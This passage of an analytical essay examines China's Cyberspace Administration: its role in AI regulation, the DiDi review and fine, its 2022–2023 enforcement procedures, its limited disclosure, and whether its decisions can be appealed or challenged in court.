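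Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC would keep its lead in AI regulation. The CAC exists mainly to control online content, which made it a natural choice to write rules on news feeds and deepfakes. He thought it might struggle to lead other ministries once regulation moved on to self-driving cars, finance or advanced AI research. He expected the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to gain influence as attention turned to industrial uses, and thought the Ministry of Science and Technology might too.

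Later developments support Horsley's analysis only in part. In September 2026, China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* reported that Chinese authorities had drawn up around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. The ministries of education and commerce and the National Health Commission had written guidelines on using AI in their own sectors, and the industry ministry had written guidelines for communications. The figure of 20 comes from an official of the national domain-name registry and is not broken down by agency, so it does not show how much of the work the CAC still does.

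Other bodies have become more active, as Sheehan expected. But the guidelines China Daily describes concern the use of AI in particular sectors, and they do not put another ministry in charge of AI services offered to the public. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's stricter enforcement to new sector-specific rules and requirements to label AI-generated content. Labelling is the main duty in the deep synthesis provisions, which the CAC drafted, so the CAC's early work still affects what companies have to do.

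A national AI law could change the CAC's position more than any of these guidelines. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan listed a draft among the bills it was preparing for the legislature but did not name a drafting body. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024. In September 2026 Zheng Ning, a legal scholar at the Communication University of China, was still calling for a cohesive framework of regulations defining the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. An AI law could expressly give the CAC the power to make rules on AI, as the Cryptography Law did for the cryptography administration, and the amended Legislation Law would then clearly cover the CAC. The legislature could also give that power to a ministry.

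## How the CAC punishes, what it discloses and whether it can be challenged

The CAC and its local offices enforce their rules by summoning companies for talks, issuing warnings and fines, and ordering websites and apps to close. Horsley opens her 2022 study with the DiDi case, in which outsiders could learn very little about why the CAC punished the company or which legal provisions it relied on.

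### The DiDi case

DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in a New York listing on 30 June 2021. On 2 July, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, of the company, citing unspecified risks to data and national security. It barred DiDi from registering new users during the review, and soon afterwards ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information.

The DigiChina study explains that DiDi had not needed Chinese approval to sell shares in the United States. The review rules then in force covered purchases of products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, which a share listing did not seem to involve. On 10 July, eight days into the review, the CAC proposed extending the rules to foreign listings. Horsley describes the revision as applying to operators of critical information infrastructure that held personal information on more than a million people.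 She writes that the CAC issued the draft and approved the final version alone, although the Cybersecurity Law requires it to act with other departments. But elsewhere she attributes the review measures to the CAC "and other authorities", so other departments may have had some part in the final text.

The original rules generally allowed 45 days for a review and up to three and a half months in contested cases, and the revision raised the limit for contested cases to five months. The DiDi review took more than a year. In July 2022 the CAC announced the fine of US$1.2 billion for violating all of the Three Laws. It published a short statement and an interview with an unnamed official, who listed many unlawful acts by DiDi but did not explain what had prompted the review. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies could not use it to learn what the law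 required of them.

Horsley infers from the long delay and the missing decision that the CAC "may have been motivated more by political than data security concerns". She adds that DiDi may have angered the CAC by listing after the regulator had asked it to wait. The dates and the missing decision are well documented, but the motive is a guess, and she words it as one. The delay could have a more ordinary cause, because the case began as a security review and ended as a punishment under three statutes, and the time limits for reviews may not apply to punishments. Political and data-security motives are also hard to separate here, because recent Party policy had called for closer scrutiny of data leaving the country.

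Horsley's argument is stronger when she questions the CAC's legal authority. As well as challenging the review itself, she doubts that the CAC had clear authority to stop new registrations or order the apps removed.

The CAC disclosed even less about two other companies that it placed under review shortly after DiDi. It announced no result for either, and the companies issued short statements that they had corrected unspecified security problems. The CAC has continued to use these reviews. *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists later reviews of the academic database CNKI in June 2022 and the American chipmaker Micron in March 2023.

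### The enforcement procedures of 2017, 2022 and 2023

When the CAC fined DiDi under data and privacy laws, its only published enforcement procedures were for online content. DigiChina's *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017) translates these procedures, which took effect in June 2017. They broadly follow the Administrative Punishment Law, which governs how administrative organs impose fines and other penalties. The legislature substantially revised that law in January 2021, strengthening due process, but the CAC had not updated its procedures when Horsley published her study.

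A month later, on 8 September 2022, the CAC published a draft that extended the procedures to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It had just turned its enforcement staff into a separate bureau. In her November article for DigiChina, Horsley found that most of the new wording came from the revised Administrative Punishment Law. The draft excluded illegally obtained evidence, for example, and barred officials from fining a company twice for the same violation. But she thought the CAC had chosen its additions carefully, because it left out several of the law's protections.

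The CAC issued the final procedures in March 2023, and they took effect on 1 June. The table compares them with the draft, using Horsley's translation, DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022). The entries for the final version come from WilmerHale's summary and a shorter one, China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023).

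| Protection | 2022 draft | Final 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | On request, before large fines, closures, loss of licences and other heavy penalties | Kept |
| Legal review before a decision | Required if a case involves major public interests or is legally complex, or if it affects major private interests and has had a hearing | Kept |
| Deadline for a decision | 90 days, plus 60 in complex cases. The office handling the case could then extend it again | 90 days plus 60. The next office up, or the CAC, decides on any further extension |
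| Reconsideration and lawsuits | Available to a party that disputes a penalty | Kept |
| Separation of investigators from hearing officers | Left out | Neither summary mentions it |
| Time limit on punishment | No period stated, but a case must fall within the "statutory time period" | Neither summary mentions it |
| Publication of decisions with social impact | Left out | Neither summary mentions it |
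| Compensation for unlawful enforcement | Left out | Neither summary mentions it |

The summaries are short, so the final text may contain some of the protections they do not mention. The draft seems to adopt the Administrative Punishment Law's time limits by reference, because Article 18 in Horsley's own translation lets an office open a case only within the statutory period. That law normally allows two years for punishing a violation, and five where the violation endangers life, health or financial security and causes harm. Horsley's objection that the draft had no such limit therefore needs qualifying.

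A more serious gap is that the draft would not prevent the official who investigated a company from also chairing its hearing. The company could ask for an official with a personal interest in the case to step aside, but having investigated the case would not by itself count as such an interest.

The new rule on extensions makes local offices more accountable to the offices above them, since they can no longer prolong a case indefinitely on their own. It does little to restrain the central CAC, which presumably decides on its own extensions, so a case as long as DiDi's could still comply with the 2023 procedures. Unlike the draft, the final version also requires city and county offices to report cases involving national security to the next level up.

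Horsley argues that the CAC and its local offices are not administrative organs, and so do not appear to be technically subject to the parts of the Administrative Punishment Law they choose not to adopt. Some of the draft's wording suggests that they are administrative organs. The draft cites that law as one of its bases, and the law defines an administrative punishment as one that an administrative organ imposes. Article 14 of the draft also requires cyberspace offices to transfer a case that belongs to "another administrative organ". The word "another" implies that cyberspace offices are administrative organs themselves, by the same reasoning Horsley applied to the phrase "State Council departments". Such wording is only modest evidence in either direction, and a court might give it no weight.

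### What the CAC does not publish

Besides the missing annual information report and rulemaking agenda, Horsley found that the CAC did not publish several other things that Chinese agencies normally do:

- the document that sets out its main duties, internal structure and staffing
- its annual budget and final accounts
- its own rules on open government information
- a web page for the information it must disclose, or a channel for requesting more.

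The CAC published the names and short biographies of its director and deputy directors, many of its rules, and some lists of licence holders. It released only summaries of some documents.

Party status does not fully explain these gaps. Many Party organisations publish their budgets, and at least one local cyberspace office published an annual information report. A CAC deputy director, Niu Yibing, sat on the national leading group for open government while the CAC published no such report.

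However, the CAC's Party status gives it a legal argument for refusing information requests, because the Supreme People's Court's 2018 exemption for Party information generally covers information that Party organisations produce, as well as joint documents. The CAC can act under its Party name or its state name, and its choice may affect whether the public has a right to a document. The State Council's principle of judging merged bodies by their function would limit that argument only for work the CAC does independently and in its state name.

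Some of the gaps may have closed since 2022, but the layout of the CAC's website gives little sign of it. In November 2026, the main menu shown above a People's Daily article that the CAC reposted had no heading for government information disclosure, though such information could still be on a page under another heading.

The CAC has begun to publish more about its work. On 27 April 2025 it issued a 278-page report on the development of internet law in 2024. According to the journalists Ren Wendai and Zhang Ruonan, this was the first comprehensive annual report on the subject in the CAC's own name. Its main subjects are legislation, enforcement, the courts, legal education and international work, according to Mok's *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model* (2025). Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025) describes the report's plans for stronger oversight of AI-generated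 content, recommendation algorithms and automated decisions.

The report gives enforcement totals for 2024, many of which the CAC had already released. Officials summoned 11,159 websites and platforms for talks and warned or fined 4,046. According to DLA Piper's *China recent enforcement trends* (2025), they also ordered 585 websites to suspend or update functions and took down 200 apps. Together with the industry ministry, the CAC closed 10,946 websites or revoked their licences and shut 107,802 accounts.

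These figures show the scale of enforcement, which was hard to see from individual cases such as DiDi's. But companies cannot learn from them what counted as a violation or why one platform received a fine and another a warning. The figures also leave out appeals, lawsuits and requests for information, so they do not replace the annual information report that Horsley looked for.

In June 2026 the CAC issued its first annual report on personal information protection. According to 网信中国's *国家互联网信息办公室发布《中国个人信息保护报告（2025年）》* (2026), the report's appendix collects laws, national standards and representative court cases. The cases could give companies some of the guidance that the DiDi announcement did not, although they show how judges, rather than the CAC, apply the law. Like the 2025 report, the new report covers a field of policy and does not fill the gaps in what the CAC publishes about its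 own structure and finances.

### Appeals and lawsuits

Since 2017, the CAC's enforcement procedures have provided for challenges to penalties through administrative reconsideration and lawsuits. The 2022 draft required every penalty decision to state the facts, evidence, legal basis and ways to appeal, so a punished company should receive reasons even if the public does not. The company would normally have to comply while its appeal was pending, though the daily surcharge for late payment would stop accumulating.

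These rights cover penalties but not all of the CAC's other actions. A company that disputes a security assessment of its data exports can only ask the CAC to reassess it, and the second result is final. Horsley thought the results of cybersecurity reviews might be final too. If so, a company in DiDi's position could contest its fine but not the review that led to it. The rights probably don't cover the talks to which the CAC summons companies either, because the draft offered appeals only against punishments. In 2024 the CAC and its local offices summoned almost three times as many platforms as they warned or fined.

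Reconsideration of a decision by the central CAC would also be a weak check because, according to Horsley, the department that made the decision hears the appeal. She found no information on whether the CAC had ever heard such an appeal. Its website offered only a channel for complaints about breaches of Party discipline and a mailbox for writing to the director. Compensation is uncertain too, since the statutes provide it for harm caused by administrative organs and the CAC's own rules did not mention it.

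A court would offer a more independent hearing, but Horsley located no lawsuit against the central CAC, and courts treated its local counterparts differently in two cases. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's internet information office was not an administrative organ and could not be sued as one. In 2020 a Shanghai appeal court dismissed a case over an information request because the information was not open to disclosure. The Shanghai office had answered the request and apparently did not dispute that it was a proper defendant.

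The Harbin ruling is more direct evidence because the court ruled on the office's status. The Shanghai court could dismiss its case on other grounds, and if neither side raised the office's status, the judges had little reason to examine it. Still, the Shanghai office acted as if the government's disclosure rules applied to it. The ruling's title gives both the office's state name and its Party name, so the court evidently knew it was both a state and a Party body. Both rulings concern local offices, and neither establishes whether a court in Beijing would hear a case against the central CAC.

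Companies that depend on the CAC for licences and data-export approvals also have good reason to accept a fine quietly, even if they could sue. A published court decision accepting or rejecting a case against the central CAC would be much better evidence than anything now known.

### Higher fines and the enforcement of AI rules

The CAC's procedures determine how it reaches a penalty, but the size of the penalty depends on the statutes. In September 2022, the CAC proposed heavier penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature adopted amendments on 28 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, if the consequences are particularly severe, a network operator that fails to remove prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the managers responsible up to 1 million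 yuan. The same maximums apply to security failures that do particularly severe damage, such as disabling critical infrastructure.

Ten million yuan is about a thousandth of DiDi's fine, so a fine as large as DiDi's would still need a basis in another statute. The amendments do address one of Horsley's doubts about the DiDi case. In 2022 she noted that the proposed amendments expressly allowed officials to close websites but not to take down apps. The final text allows them to close apps for several kinds of violation, but it leaves infringement of personal information rights, the stated reason for removing DiDi's apps, to other laws.

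Two further changes bear on the CAC's legal status. A new article requires cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership, which fits the CAC's position as a Party institution but would apply equally to an ordinary ministry. Another new article applies the Administrative Punishment Law's provisions on reduced and waived penalties to violations of the Cybersecurity Law, so a company can now invoke them whether or not the CAC is an administrative organ. This article does not cover the Administrative Punishment Law's requirements on publishing decisions or separating investigators from hearing officers.

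The amended law still distinguishes cyberspace departments from the State Council's departments. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 9 gives overall coordination to the cyberspace departments and lists the State Council's departments separately. The legislature could have used the amendment to clarify what kind of body the CAC is, but it did not.

The amendments also add an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research and strengthening safety supervision. None of the amended penalty clauses refers to this article, so the CAC still has to punish violations of its AI rules under other provisions. It was already enforcing those rules before the amendments. MLex's *China Internet regulators targeted app-data violations, AI in 2024* (2025) reports that the CAC's review of its 2024 enforcement covered the misuse of AI and companies that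 offered AI services without completing compliance procedures.

Horsley's question about published decisions also applies to AI cases, which she did not study. The People's Daily article describes a blogger who used AI to fabricate a video of flooding at a motorway toll station and a blueberry farm. The video disrupted local flood relief. Cyberspace officials ordered the platform to deal with the accounts involved, and the police punished the blogger. The article does not name the city, state the penalty or mention the rules on labelling AI-generated content, so another platform could not learn from the case which rule the officials applied.
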